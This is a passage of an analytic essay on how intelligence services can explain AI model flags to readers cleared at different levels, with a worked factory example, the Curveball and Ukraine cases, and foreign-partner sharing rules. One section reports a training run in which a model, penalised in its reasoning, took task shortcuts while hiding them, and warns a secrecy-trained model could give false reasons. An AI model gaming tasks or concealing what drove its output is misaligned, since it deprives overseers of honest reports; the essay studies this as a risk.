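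Public evidence can honestly replace secret evidence in an explanation if it has the same effect on the model, which an analyst can test by swapping the inputs. Suppose the factory scores 0.51 without any image, and the secret radar image raises the score to 0.94. If a commercial radar image raises it to 0.91 instead, it adds 0.40, compared with 0.43 for the secret image. The analyst should also compare saliency maps, because the model could reach a similar score from different features. If the maps match too, the officer can present the commercial image as a fair representation of what the model used.

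If the commercial image gives only 0.58, the model relied on detail that the image lacks. The officer can still include the image, as with the accounts, but should say that it supports the same conclusion and that the model did not use it. Probably no public evidence could replace the emails in this test.

### The factory explanation in four versions

The versions below assume that the chief AI officer has found that the factory model can't reasonably reveal its training data, so the highest-level default doesn't apply to its outputs. They also assume that the commercial radar image passed the swap test. The officer labels a contribution above 0.40 "high", one between 0.20 and 0.40 "medium" and anything lower "low".

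In past cases where the model was given intercepted emails, 50 of the 60 sites it flagged turned out to make missile fuel. Where it had no emails, 10 of the 20 sites it flagged did.

| Version | Reasons kept | Reasons removed | Stated reliability | Caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, for the analyst | Emails 0.44, radar 0.29, shipping 0.11; the mixer order; the similar plant identified in 2021 | None | Right in 50 of 60 flags where it had emails | Sixty cases is a small number, and the owner may have planted some emails |
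| Top Secret without the compartment, for a colleague in another office | Unusual equipment purchases (high), the original radar image (medium), shipping (low) | The emails as the source of the purchasing information, exact contributions, the 2021 plant | Right in about five of six comparable flags; the purchasing source has a good record | The reader can't check the purchasing source |
| Secret, for the policy official | Tanks in a blurred radar image (medium), shipping (low) | The purchases, the time of the image | Right in about three of four past flags of all kinds | The listed reasons would not have raised the flag; other intelligence contributed most |
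| Unclassified, for the public | Tanks in a commercial radar image, shipping records | The labels, any reference to other intelligence on this site | Right in about three of four past flags of all kinds | The reasons may be incomplete, as in every public explanation |

The Secret version might read:

> An AI model flagged this site, and our analysts judge that it very likely makes missile fuel. Radar images of storage tanks contributed moderately to the flag, and shipping records contributed a little. Those two sources alone would not have raised the flag. Other intelligence, which we can't describe here, contributed most. About three in four of the model's past flags have proved right. An analyst also checked the company's published accounts, which the model had not used, and found almost no fertiliser sales. We would be less confident if an inspection showed that the tanks hold ordinary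 fertiliser ingredients.

The reliability figure differs between versions because the more specific figure would expose a source. If explanations gave "five in six" for sites with intercepted emails and "one in two" for sites without them, anyone who collected enough explanations could tell which sites had intercepted emails. The Secret and unclassified versions therefore use the figure for all 80 flags, of which 60 were right. This figure understates the model's record for sites like the factory and would overstate it for sites without intercepted emails, so the writer has to make clear that it covers flags of all kinds. The judgment about the factory remains "very likely" in every version, as the consistency rule requires.

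The sentence about other intelligence carries a similar risk, since it appears only when the emails made the difference. The risk seems worth taking in the Secret version, because without that sentence an official would believe that a radar image and some shipping records justified sanctions, when the model scored them at 0.34. The public version needs more caution because the owner can read it and every other public explanation.

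The public version also has to drop the "medium" and "low" labels. A reader who knew the starting score of 0.10, the bands and the flagging threshold of 0.80 could add up the highest possible values (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.70) and infer that some unnamed source must have supplied at least 0.10.

### What every version should keep

Even the public version should mention that a model was involved, unless operational or security needs prevent it. It should also give the model's error rate on comparable cases, whether a person checked the flag against other evidence, and what would change the judgment. These statements are mostly about the model and the checking, so they reveal little about how the service watched this factory.

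The error rate has to be for flagged sites, because a useless model can still have high overall accuracy. In the region with 10,000 chemical works, a model that never flagged anything would classify 9,900 of them correctly. Even the figure of 50 out of 60 is quite uncertain. If those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 91 per cent, which extends below "very likely". They are probably not a random sample, since the service could settle the purpose of some sites more easily than others.

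A human check counts only if it uses evidence that the model did not have. An analyst who rereads the intercepted emails may catch a misreading but will be fooled by the same planted message, whereas finding that the company sells almost no fertiliser adds new evidence. If nobody has checked the flag against new evidence, the writer should state that in every version.

The writer can describe what would change the judgment without showing the owner how to evade detection. The owner can hide an order for a mixer, but an inspection of the tanks is much harder to fake, and an innocent owner could offer one.

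ICD 206 requires agencies to remove sourcing information, including descriptions of a source's reliability, from the analytic products it covers before releasing them to the public. If a model counts as a source, agencies must remove its error rate too. Yet ICD 209 requires unclassified tearlines about domestic threats to describe the source's credibility, so ODNI evidently doesn't consider every such description dangerous. ODNI could resolve this by allowing agencies to keep a model's general record of accuracy in public products.

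None of these statements explains why the model picked out this factory, but for some readers they may be enough.

### Whether customers need reasons at all

The article *ai and expertise*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, defines intelligence as decision-makers' delegation of their senses and sense-making to an intelligence service. A policymaker can't observe foreign deliberations in person, so intelligence officers do it instead. The article's byline works a little like a source descriptor, because readers learn that "William Martin" is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst but not who the analyst is.

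This definition could support a case for giving customers no inner reasons. The service's analysts can see all the evidence and test the model, while the policy official has an hour and only some of the evidence. Partial reasons may be worse than none, because an official who knows that most fertiliser works have tanks might dismiss a good flag if the explanation leaves out the emails that made the tanks suspicious. Each added reason can also help a hostile reader. On this view, the official should receive the judgment, its confidence level and the model's record, and leave the rest to the analysts.

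But the official may know something that the service does not. Suppose the factory's government had paid fertiliser works to replace their mixers by the end of March. An official who had negotiated over that subsidy would recognise the innocent explanation, but only after learning that purchases had raised the score. The kind of evidence also affects whether the official should, for example, question the supplier about purchases or ask for an inspection of the tanks.

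ODNI's own rules fit poorly with complete delegation. ICD 208 ranks five principles for analytic products. The first is knowing the customer's needs, the second requires products to give customers insight into source quality and the uncertainty of the judgments, and the third is ease of reuse.

A good record also does not fully protect against a service whose judgment is deteriorating. Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, warns in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that this rarely shows up as an immediate error. If Edmondson is right, analysts could be checking flags less carefully for some time before the model's published error rate changed. An outsider who is given the service's reasons can question a weak judgment earlier.

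An essay in The Cipher Brief proposes giving customers more of the analysis, because finished documents usually omit the alternatives and biases the analyst considered. AI tools could record each step in a searchable, auditable log. This would help the analyst with full access and anyone who later checks the work. It would help the policy official less, because the official's version omits the emails for reasons of secrecy as well as time. The officer would also have more to remove from a longer record.

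The delegation argument is persuasive when applied to the model's internals, because the policy official has no use for the weights and little use for the difference between 0.44 and 0.40. The argument is much weaker when applied to the evidence on the site, and the official should learn what kind of evidence mattered whenever clearance allows.

When it doesn't, the service can still use what the official knows. Before completing an assessment, an analyst could ask the official what innocent reasons a fertiliser works might have for unusual purchases, building work or deliveries that spring. If analysts ask the same questions about every site, the official can't tell from them which evidence raised a particular flag.

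### How much of the writing software can do

The directives call for automation mainly in handling and delivering text. ICD 209 makes ODNI responsible for issuing standards for machine-readable markings, so that systems can automatically pass material between networks with different classification levels. Under ICD 710, systems that distribute intelligence should reject information without a valid marking. ICD 206 goes further, describing a planned method for using digital certificates to tailor each reader's access to the cited sources.

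With such tools, software could build the four versions from one master text by showing each reader only the permitted paragraphs. None of the four directives describes a system that writes those paragraphs or determines what to tell a less-cleared reader in place of a missing one. If software only deleted the paragraph on the emails, the policy official would see "radar, medium" and "shipping, low" with no warning that the radar and shipping evidence could not have raised the flag by itself.

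An officer with full access should write that warning, because a language model would have to read the emails to draft it and might then leak them. Separate software on the Top Secret network could then compare the versions and catch a judgment that had weakened from "very likely" to "likely", or remaining numbers from which a reader could calculate the missing one.

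## Testing whether a sanitised explanation still informs its reader

The Secret version of the factory explanation contains only what the policy official is allowed to see, but the official could still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Before releasing it, the officer can check whether the versions agree, whether the stated reasons match what drove the model, and whether the official would make the same decision as someone who had read everything. The officer can also have a colleague pose as the factory's owner and try to work out the source.

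### Comparing the text with the full version and with the model

The consistency check is the quickest. The officer breaks the Secret version into statements and finds the basis for each one in the full version. The officer also has to consider what a reader will infer. For example, "radar images and shipping records" sounds like two independent sources. If the shipping vendor had used radar images of docked ships to fill gaps in its records, the phrase could appear in both versions, but only a reader of the full version would learn that the sources overlapped.

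Two versions of an explanation can agree and both be wrong about the model, so the faithfulness check has to use the model itself. An analyst removes, one at a time, the inputs that the explanation mentions and records each new score. With the emails and radar images but no shipping records, the factory scores 0.75. That is below the threshold of 0.80, so the model would not have flagged the site without the shipping records.

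"Shipping records contributed a little" is therefore accurate as an average, since their SHAP value is 0.11, but misleading. If the official later heard that the vendor had confused two ports, they would reasonably assume that the mistake made no difference to the result, because the records were only a minor reason for it. The officer should add that the site would not have reached the threshold without these records.

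The analyst should also run the model on only the inputs that the text mentions. For the Secret version, these are the radar images and shipping records, which account for only about 29 per cent of the rise in the score. That version is faithful only because it includes a warning that these inputs alone would not have triggered the flag.

Removing an input can create a case unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to the gap itself. Analysts can reduce this problem by replacing the input with records from an ordinary fertiliser works.

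### When a language model writes the sanitised version

A language model could draft the lower versions in seconds, and an agency might train it to keep secrets by penalising any text that mentions a source. An accident at Google suggests how this could go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well on a task without doing it properly. The penalty also covered the model's written reasoning by mistake. The share of shortcuts that the model took but failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

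Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

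This result is only a warning by analogy, because it comes from one small run, outside the training of any released model, and concerns cheating on tasks. But a penalty for mentioning intercepted emails would also reward a model for leaving them out of its text, whether or not they had affected its judgment. The model might learn to read the emails, conclude that the site very likely makes missile fuel, and give the tanks as its reason. The policy official would then get a false reason, and the analyst with full access, who is allowed to know about the emails, might find no mention of them in the model's reasoning either.

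An agency can avoid this by not penalising the reasoning, showing it only to fully cleared staff, and removing the sources from a copy in a separate step. It can also test the writer by running it with and without the emails. If the judgment drops from "very likely" to "unlikely" without the emails, an explanation that gives the tanks as the main reason is unfaithful.

Reading the draft closely is a poor substitute for testing whether it still informs its reader. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because the writing sounds authoritative.

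### What one flag is worth, and what two are worth

An explanation can be consistent and faithful and still mislead a reader about how likely a flag is to be right. Suppose the service screens a region with a simpler model than the one that flagged the factory. The model scans 10,000 sites, of which 100 make missile fuel. It flags 90 of those 100, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 198 sites. Of its 288 flags, 90 are right, so a flagged site has about a 31 per cent chance of being a missile-fuel plant.

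A tearline that says only "the model is 90% accurate" suggests that most of the sites the model flags make missile fuel, when only about three in ten do. The 90 per cent is the model's recall, the share of missile-fuel sites that it flags, but the reader needs its precision, the share of flagged sites that make missile fuel. The tearline can give the precision without revealing anything about the source: "About three in ten of the sites this model flags make missile fuel."

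A flag that is right 31 per cent of the time can still be useful if the reader knows the figure. *To Know What You Do Not Know* (van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues, 2024), a survey, describes a system that predicted crime in Washington, DC with high accuracy but marked the whole downtown pedestrian area as dangerous, so police could not act on it. Officers searching for roadside bombs in Iraq had less accurate systems, right perhaps 30 per cent of the time, but found them more useful because the systems took account of their own uncertainty.

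Suppose another model with the same error rates flags the same site. If the two models make their mistakes independently, the second will also flag 81 of the 90 real plants and about 4 of the 198 innocent sites. So about 95 per cent of the 85 sites with two flags are real plants. The odds give the same result. Each independent flag multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, so they rise from 1:99 to 45:99 after one flag and 2,025:99 after two.

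If both flags rest on the same hidden image, the models may make the same mistakes, such as taking the same shadow for a tank. In that case, the second flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 31 per cent. If the models share only some mistakes, the chance is somewhere in between. For example, if the other model repeats a quarter of the mistakes and still catches 81 of the real plants, about 62 per cent of the sites with two flags are real.

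A reader who isn't allowed to know the source can't tell which of these figures applies. Two tearlines that each say "an AI model flagged this site" look the same even if the right figure is 31 per cent for one and 95 per cent for the other. Van Gerwen and colleagues point out that the same difficulty arises between people, since someone who receives findings from two analysts can't easily assess how uncertain the underlying sources are.

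The service can solve this without describing the image by giving the two models' combined record: "Of the sites that both models flagged, about three in ten make missile fuel." It could also put the image's unclassified source identifier on both explanations, so the reader can see that they share a source. The combined record is safer, because a hostile reader who collected many explanations could use the identifiers to group the flags by source.

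### How one hidden source supported a major judgment

US intelligence agencies made a similar mistake with a human source before the invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 they issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of joint assessment, which concluded with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. That judgment relied heavily on reports of mobile germ-weapon factories. Nearly all of those reports came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. In 2005 a presidential commission reported on how this happened.

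A foreign intelligence service was questioning Curveball and would not let the Americans see him. It said he would refuse to speak to them and said several times that he spoke no English. The service passed its notes to Defense HUMINT, the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Defense HUMINT saw itself as a "conduit" and did not try to check whether he was telling the truth.

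Warnings about Curveball began in May 2000, when a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA managed to meet him and noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. By early 2001 the service handling him was calling him "out of control" and could not find him. That year, images of the site where he had placed the mobile factories showed a wall across their route. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive US intelligence. In April 2002 another foreign service said it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

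The CIA's weapons analysts knew about these problems, but the agency did not share its operational messages about Curveball with analysts elsewhere. Readers of the Estimate learned even less, because its drafters attributed the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources", although Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and each of the others only one. One of those others was linked to an Iraqi exile group. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not recall his report, and the drafters used it.

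The drafters also described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". They apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would think he was reliable. They did not mention that the service handling him had never given US intelligence direct access to him.

Secrecy within the CIA misled its own officers too. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the handling service told a CIA division chief that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and added that the service would deny this publicly. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence and did not know how heavily the analysts relied on Curveball.

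At a heated meeting that December, one of the division's officers argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source. The analyst's view prevailed, and an official who summarised the meeting played down the doubts. Secretary of State Colin Powell had not heard those doubts when he presented the claims to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003. The division chief said he had warned both the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and its director, George Tenet. McLaughlin did not remember any such warning, and Tenet said they had not discussed Curveball.

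After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of mobile weapons factories. Curveball's former supervisors said his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed it had started the programme. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. Its officers concluded that he had made up his reports, probably to gain asylum, and the agency formally recalled them that May.

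The Estimate could have disclosed how much it depended on Curveball and still protected him. In December 2000 the agencies had already told readers that similar claims came from "a single source" and that they could not confirm them, so repeating those words would have revealed nothing new about him. A consistency check should have caught the change to "multiple sensitive sources", which gave a very different impression than a count of the reports would have.

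Secrecy was only part of the failure, however. The CIA's weapons analysts had seen the warnings and still believed Curveball, and the commission mainly blamed the strong assumption that Iraq had such weapons. But readers outside the agency never had the chance to discount his claims. One senior analyst said that much of the agencies' confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons rested on their confidence about its biological ones, so Curveball's inventions also made them more confident about chemical weapons, which he had not reported on.

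### What changed after Curveball

Before the reforms, analysts usually could not tell whether multiple CIA reports came from one person or several. In September 2004 the CIA introduced fuller source descriptions to help analysts judge credibility. Defense HUMINT began attaching its warnings to a fabricator's earlier reports, so analysts no longer had to remember that a warning existed. Collectors from both organisations also began helping to draft Estimates from the start of the process.

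Dawn reported that Thomas Fingar, who supervised Estimates as deputy director of national intelligence for analysis, said collectors now had to re-examine all their sources, including intercepts and satellite images. Congress's 2004 intelligence reform law gave a powerful boost to changes in how the agencies structured and presented Estimates, according to *Change and Continuity*, published by the CIA. The sourcing rules in ICD 206 address the Curveball problem directly, because a summary of the most important sources would have shown readers how much depended on one man.

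In a speech, Fingar (2008) traced the changes from the Iraq estimate to the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. He had helped to run the reforms he described, so his account is weak evidence that they worked. Many analysts had not wanted the reforms. *From Mandate to Results* (2024), in the CIA's journal, reports that most believed they were already doing good work and did not need outside supervision.

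A service could apply the same reforms to its models by retesting a model before relying on it for a major judgment and recording which flags used each image or message. If the emails about the factory turned out to be planted, staff could then find every flag that depended on them, rerun the model without the emails and warn the readers.

### Would the reader make the same decision?

A service can test how sanitising affects readers by using flags whose outcomes it already knows. The factory model has 80 such flags, 60 right and 20 wrong. One group of officials reads the full explanations and another reads the Secret ones, and both decide which owners to sanction. The groups need different people, because nobody can forget a source after reading about it. Everyone in the first group also needs access to the compartment.

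Suppose each group reaches a collective decision on every flag, with these results.

| Version the group read | Sanctions on the 60 correct flags | Sanctions on the 20 wrong flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Secret | 45 | 15 | 60 |

Readers of the Secret version sanction three-quarters of the owners whether the flag was right or wrong, so the explanations do not help them tell good flags from bad ones. Comparing totals would suggest that the Secret version works well, because both groups sanction 60 of the 80 owners. The service should therefore compare decisions flag by flag and include enough wrong flags.

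The test should also have a third group that receives only the flag and the model's general record. If readers of the Secret version do no better than this group, the sanitised reasons may make the official more comfortable with a decision, but they don't improve it.

Experiments on how people use AI advice show why wrong flags matter. One research team built a close replica of a real military targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the system, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage, but explanations reduced this distrust.

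A field experiment outside the military shows the danger of persuasive explanations. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) describes 228 evaluators who made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation, and others saw the recommendation with written reasons. Evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendation, particularly when the recommendation was to reject an idea. Persuasive written reasons contributed to this agreement.

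iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that written reasons made evaluators defer more than recommendations alone did. Some of the rejections were wrong, and the reasons led evaluators to turn down more good ideas.

In both settings, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's recommendations. This helps when people would otherwise reject good advice, but it also makes them more likely to follow bad advice. A rise in trust therefore can't show that a sanitised explanation informs its reader. Neither experiment compared full explanations with ones cut for secrecy, so intelligence services would have to run that comparison themselves.

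Corroboration also affects trust. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, examined how to present AI-supported intelligence to senior decision-makers. According to techUK's (2024) summary, decision-makers were more willing to trust such intelligence when an interpretable, non-AI source supported it. This makes sense only if the other source did not rely on the same evidence as the model.

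The study also found that decision-makers' technical knowledge varied greatly, and recommended standard terms for the limits of AI. Standard terms may not be enough, since Van Gerwen and colleagues report that people interpret terms such as "likely" differently even when they have the definitions. In the research they reviewed, readers understood probability better with numbers than with words alone, although one study found that less experienced analysts became overconfident when they used numbers. The reader test could include the phrase "about three in four" in some copies and leave it out of others.

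This test needs a fair number of readers. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues randomly assigned 30 participants to groups to study what an AI tool added to intelligence analysis. With 15 readers in each group, a single case would show little. If 12 readers of the full version and 8 readers of the Secret version chose sanctions, the difference could easily be due to chance. A service could learn more from a small group by giving each person many past flags. It also doesn't need to test every new explanation, as long as it tests each standard format and retests when the format changes.

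### Can a colleague find the source?

The last check is for the opposite fault, an explanation that reveals too much. A colleague without access to the compartment plays the factory's owner and receives the draft, earlier releases and whatever the real owner would know about the business, such as who handled the purchases.

Before reading the draft, the colleague lists the possible sources and gives each a probability, for example 20 per cent each for intercepted mail, an informant, a bank, a supplier and a customs office. If the draft refers only to "unusual equipment purchases", the figures may hardly change. If it refers to "a sharp rise in messages to a supplier", intercepted mail might go up to 70 per cent. The officer needs the figures from both before and after reading, because a colleague who guesses correctly may already have suspected that source. Asking several colleagues reduces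 the effect of one lucky guess.

Sometimes no wording will pass both this check and the reader test. The word "messages" might help the official recognise a weak flag but also lead the owner to the intercepted mail. If the officer makes the phrase vague enough that the colleague can no longer identify the source, it may no longer help anyone decide. In that case the officer should give the official the judgment, the model's record and a plain statement that the main reason is secret. If the official needs that reason to decide on sanctions, the service should consider granting them access to the compartment.

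## Explaining a flag to a foreign partner

A US official who needs the secret reason for a flag can sometimes get clearance to see it. The service can rarely give a foreign partner that access, even when it is asking the partner to stop a ship. In the factory example, the partner's coastguard would have to board a vessel carrying the factory's cargo, and its commanders would want to know why. Any explanation they receive must first satisfy additional rules on sharing information with foreign governments.

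### Who can approve release abroad

The main rules are in ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (ICD 403), which dates from March 2013 and is still on ODNI's list of directives. Agencies may share intelligence abroad if doing so is lawful, is clearly in the national interest, and can be expected to bring an identifiable benefit to the United States. The directive distinguishes disclosure, which means showing intelligence to foreign officials without leaving a copy, from release, which means letting them keep one. Under disclosure, a US officer could let the coastguard's commander read a paragraph about the mixers and then take the copy back.

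Only government officials can approve either step, so software could draft the partner's version of an explanation but not clear it. If another agency collected the emails and marked them as needing its permission, the officer must ask that agency, which generally has seven working days to answer a routine request. As with tearline requests, the agency must give reasons for a refusal and consider other wording, and the Director of National Intelligence makes the final decision. A ship could sail within seven working days, and ODNI has separate *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release*.

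ODNI's companion guidance, *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, covers what an agency may share. The agency should be confident that the partner will protect the intelligence about as well as the United States does, will not pass it on without approval, and will use it only for the stated purpose. Some items generally need the Director's approval, including anything that would identify a source by description or endanger a collection activity by revealing it "directly or by inference".

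Sharing intelligence about the partner's own country also generally requires the Director's approval. Suppose one email shows the factory's owner bribing an official at the partner's main port. The bribe would be an excellent reason to stop the ship at sea, but sharing it would reveal to the partner that the United States has intelligence on its port officials.

Many explanations never reach the foreign partner. Byman (2025), in an essay on US intelligence sharing, argues that the release system often defaults to a marking that bars release to foreigners, even when the information does not involve highly sensitive sources. Under ICD 403, agencies are supposed to use such markings as little as possible and to separate what they can share from what they can't, for example with tearlines, but someone has to do this for each flag.

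### How a third country's report can block an explanation

Intelligence services customarily pass on information from another government only with that government's consent. The US criteria make this a rule, which also covers intelligence from a "combined effort" with another government.

Suppose the model flags a warehouse in the same port with a score of 0.86. From a starting score of 0.10, US radar images add 0.40, US intercepts add 0.28, and a report from a third country's informant adds 0.08. About nine-tenths of the rise comes from US data, but without the informant's report the model would score the warehouse at 0.78, just below the flagging threshold of 0.80.

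The officer can't show the partner the report or reveal that it exists. If the officer gives the score with only the two US contributions, the partner could calculate that 0.08 is missing. Leaving out the score as well would hide the gap, but the partner would believe that US evidence alone had raised the flag. The officer may not be able to share even the flag by itself, because it depends on the third country's report. The criteria don't address whether a model's score counts as intelligence obtained from a government that supplied one of its inputs. A cautious lawyer would probably treat it that way when the flag depends on that input.

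The service could ask the third country for consent, but the request would reveal which site interests the United States and which partner it wants to tell. Consent is also harder to get when more governments contribute. If a flag depends on reports from three governments, and each independently agrees 80 per cent of the time, the service can explain only about half of such flags.

Alternatively, the service could run the model again without the foreign report and explain the resulting score of 0.78. The partner would get a complete and faithful explanation of a weaker score, and could decide whether that score justified watching the ship instead of boarding it. If the service routinely calculated both scores, it would know before asking a partner to act which flags it could explain.

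### What the partner can check

The service can give a partner the flag alone, the flag with a sanitised reason, the evidence, or the model.

| What the partner receives | What it can check | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The flag alone | Whether its own files show anything odd about the site and, over time, how often such flags prove right | The service is watching the site |
| The flag with a sanitised reason | Anything it can observe for itself, such as the tanks | What kind of evidence the service has |
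| The evidence | Whether the service has read it correctly, and whether it has an innocent explanation | How the service collected it and how well that source works |
| The model | How often it is wrong on sites the partner knows | The patterns it looks for, its blind spots and perhaps some training records |

A partner that reads the emails can judge the factory without trusting the model. If it has only the model, it can find out how reliable the model usually is, but not why it flagged this factory. Running the model on the radar image the United States used would confirm that the US had reported the score honestly, but it would add no independent evidence about the factory, because both flags would come from the same model and image.

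Partners often also need reasons that satisfy their own law. Suppose the partner's coastguard may board a ship only on reasonable grounds, and the ship's owner can sue for the delay. "An American model scored the factory at 0.94" would give a judge little basis for deciding whether the grounds were reasonable. The partner may not even be able to use the explanation in court, since it can use US intelligence only for the purpose the two governments agreed on. The governments should therefore settle before the boarding what the partner may tell a judge.

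A sanitised reason can help the partner find its own evidence. If the partner learns that the cargo's declared contents look doubtful, its customs officers can inspect the export papers and may find grounds they can defend openly. The court might then never learn what prompted the inspection, which is a serious drawback if the flag was wrong.

### Warning allies that Russia would invade Ukraine

In mid-October 2021 President Biden's advisers told him that Russia appeared to be planning a large attack on Ukraine. Their evidence came from intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study published by the US Army War College, describes how the administration tried to convince its allies. At a summit in Rome two weeks later, Biden gave some details to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. All except the British prime minister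 found an invasion implausible.

In mid-November Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, gave NATO's 30 ambassadors a version of the intelligence edited for a lower classification. Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states agreed with her. French and German officials questioned why Russia would invade and thought its force was too small to occupy the country, while others thought the build-up was an exercise or a bluff. The allies asked for more proof. The United States and Britain supplied some, but US agencies withheld part of theirs, especially raw intelligence. The French and German governments remained unconvinced.

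Their doubts were mainly about Russia's intentions. More pictures of tanks would not have settled those doubts, and the evidence about intentions was the hardest to share. The governments involved have not published their classified briefings, so outsiders can't tell whether any one piece of evidence changed an ally's mind.

After about a month of briefings, the two camps agreed to keep their different opinions and start planning in case the United States was right. Planning took little effort, and an ally could do it without believing the warning. Boarding a ship is a bigger commitment, but the officer with the factory flag could likewise ask a doubtful partner to first track the vessel and prepare an inspection team.

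Ukrainian President Zelensky found the US warnings too vague, and when his foreign minister pressed US officials for details, they offered none. He also had a reason to resist the warnings, since he feared an economic panic. But Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said publicly in November that his service's assessment of the timing almost matched the American one. His service had its own sources and had exchanged raw information with the US for years, which probably made the warning easier to judge.

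Some allies now want more intelligence of their own. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* describes a trend towards autonomy, including legal changes in Sweden to create a civilian foreign intelligence agency. The new agency could give Sweden more ways to check an AI flag shared by the United States.

### How officials edited and cleared the warnings

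The administration also made its case in public. *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) reports that officials looked for commercial satellite photographs of troop build-ups US spy satellites had detected. They added details from the secret briefing and from news reports, cleared the package with the intelligence agencies and gave it to the Washington Post, which published the story on 3 December. The story's estimate of up to 175,000 troops came from US intelligence, but outsiders could examine the photographs.

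On 3 February 2022, State Department spokesman Ned Price told reporters that Russia was preparing to film a staged attack with fake victims. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence, Price repeated the allegation instead of providing any. White House staff concluded that intelligence releases would work only if they were credible enough to overcome the US history of bad intelligence and propaganda.

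As requests grew, officials settled on a procedure in which White House intelligence staff rewrote the material to hide how the agencies had obtained it, and ODNI then agreed on the wording with the agency that had produced the intelligence. A form recorded who wanted the release, who would use it, the proposed wording, where the intelligence came from and why it should be released. Only high-confidence judgments qualified. Staff also learned to ask for single facts, maps or graphics instead of whole reports.

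A model's explanation would partly suit this procedure because it lists its reasons separately. The high-confidence rule is harder to meet because a high score isn't enough.

Russia invaded on 24 February, so the warnings didn't prevent the war. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said they had gained "at least a week". He worked for the administration that issued the warnings, and outsiders can't check the claim. The warnings do show that a correct explanation can fail to persuade.

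### Detailed evidence that was wrong

In 2021, allies had a reason to distrust the United States because of the Iraq war. When Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, he went well beyond a sanitised conclusion, playing intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers and showing satellite photographs and drawings of the mobile germ-weapon factories that Curveball had invented. Nilsson (2025) notes in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, a report for a NATO-accredited research centre, that the US presented its intelligence as indisputable fact and that the damage to its agencies' credibility lasted for decades.

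The recordings and photographs were genuine, but the conclusions US officials drew from them were wrong. A photograph of a truck beside a bunker doesn't show what the truck is for. The drawings looked like evidence but only illustrated one man's story, and the Council couldn't question him. A saliency map can mislead a partner in the same way, by drawing attention to the factory's tanks without showing what is in them. The service should give the partner its evidence and also say what it tried and failed to confirm.

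*Unveiling Public Safety* (Pfaff and Ripley, 2024) recommends releasing only high-confidence judgments, with their caveats but without the raw reporting. This would protect sources, but the Iraq estimate also contained high-confidence judgments that proved wrong. The recommendation would also leave a sceptical ally in much the same position as France and Germany in 2021.

Showing raw evidence doesn't always convince allies either. In 2019 the US military released a video that appeared to show an Iranian crew removing an unexploded mine from a tanker. According to Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, even allies questioned it, because the footage was ambiguous and nothing corroborated the American reading.

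Partners also know that the United States shares intelligence to influence them. ODNI's *Intelligence Diplomacy* (ICD 405), issued in January 2025, made this a formal practice, defined partly by its aim of advancing a preferred policy. The directive requires the intelligence to be objective, but a partner can't confirm that from a sanitised paragraph. Byman lists fear of manipulation among the causes of distrust.

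### Letting a trusted body see the evidence

In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe a disclosure dilemma, in which a government knows of a violation of international rules but would expose a source by proving it. An earlier draft of the book's theory chapter gives the example of Pakistan in 1978, when the United States found clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. US officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act, but they kept the intelligence to themselves.

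Carnegie and Carson see two problems with removing the sensitive details. Other governments may be unable to act on a bare conclusion, and they may not believe it, because the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome. Sharing the details only with close allies doesn't solve this. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a suspected weapons programme but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

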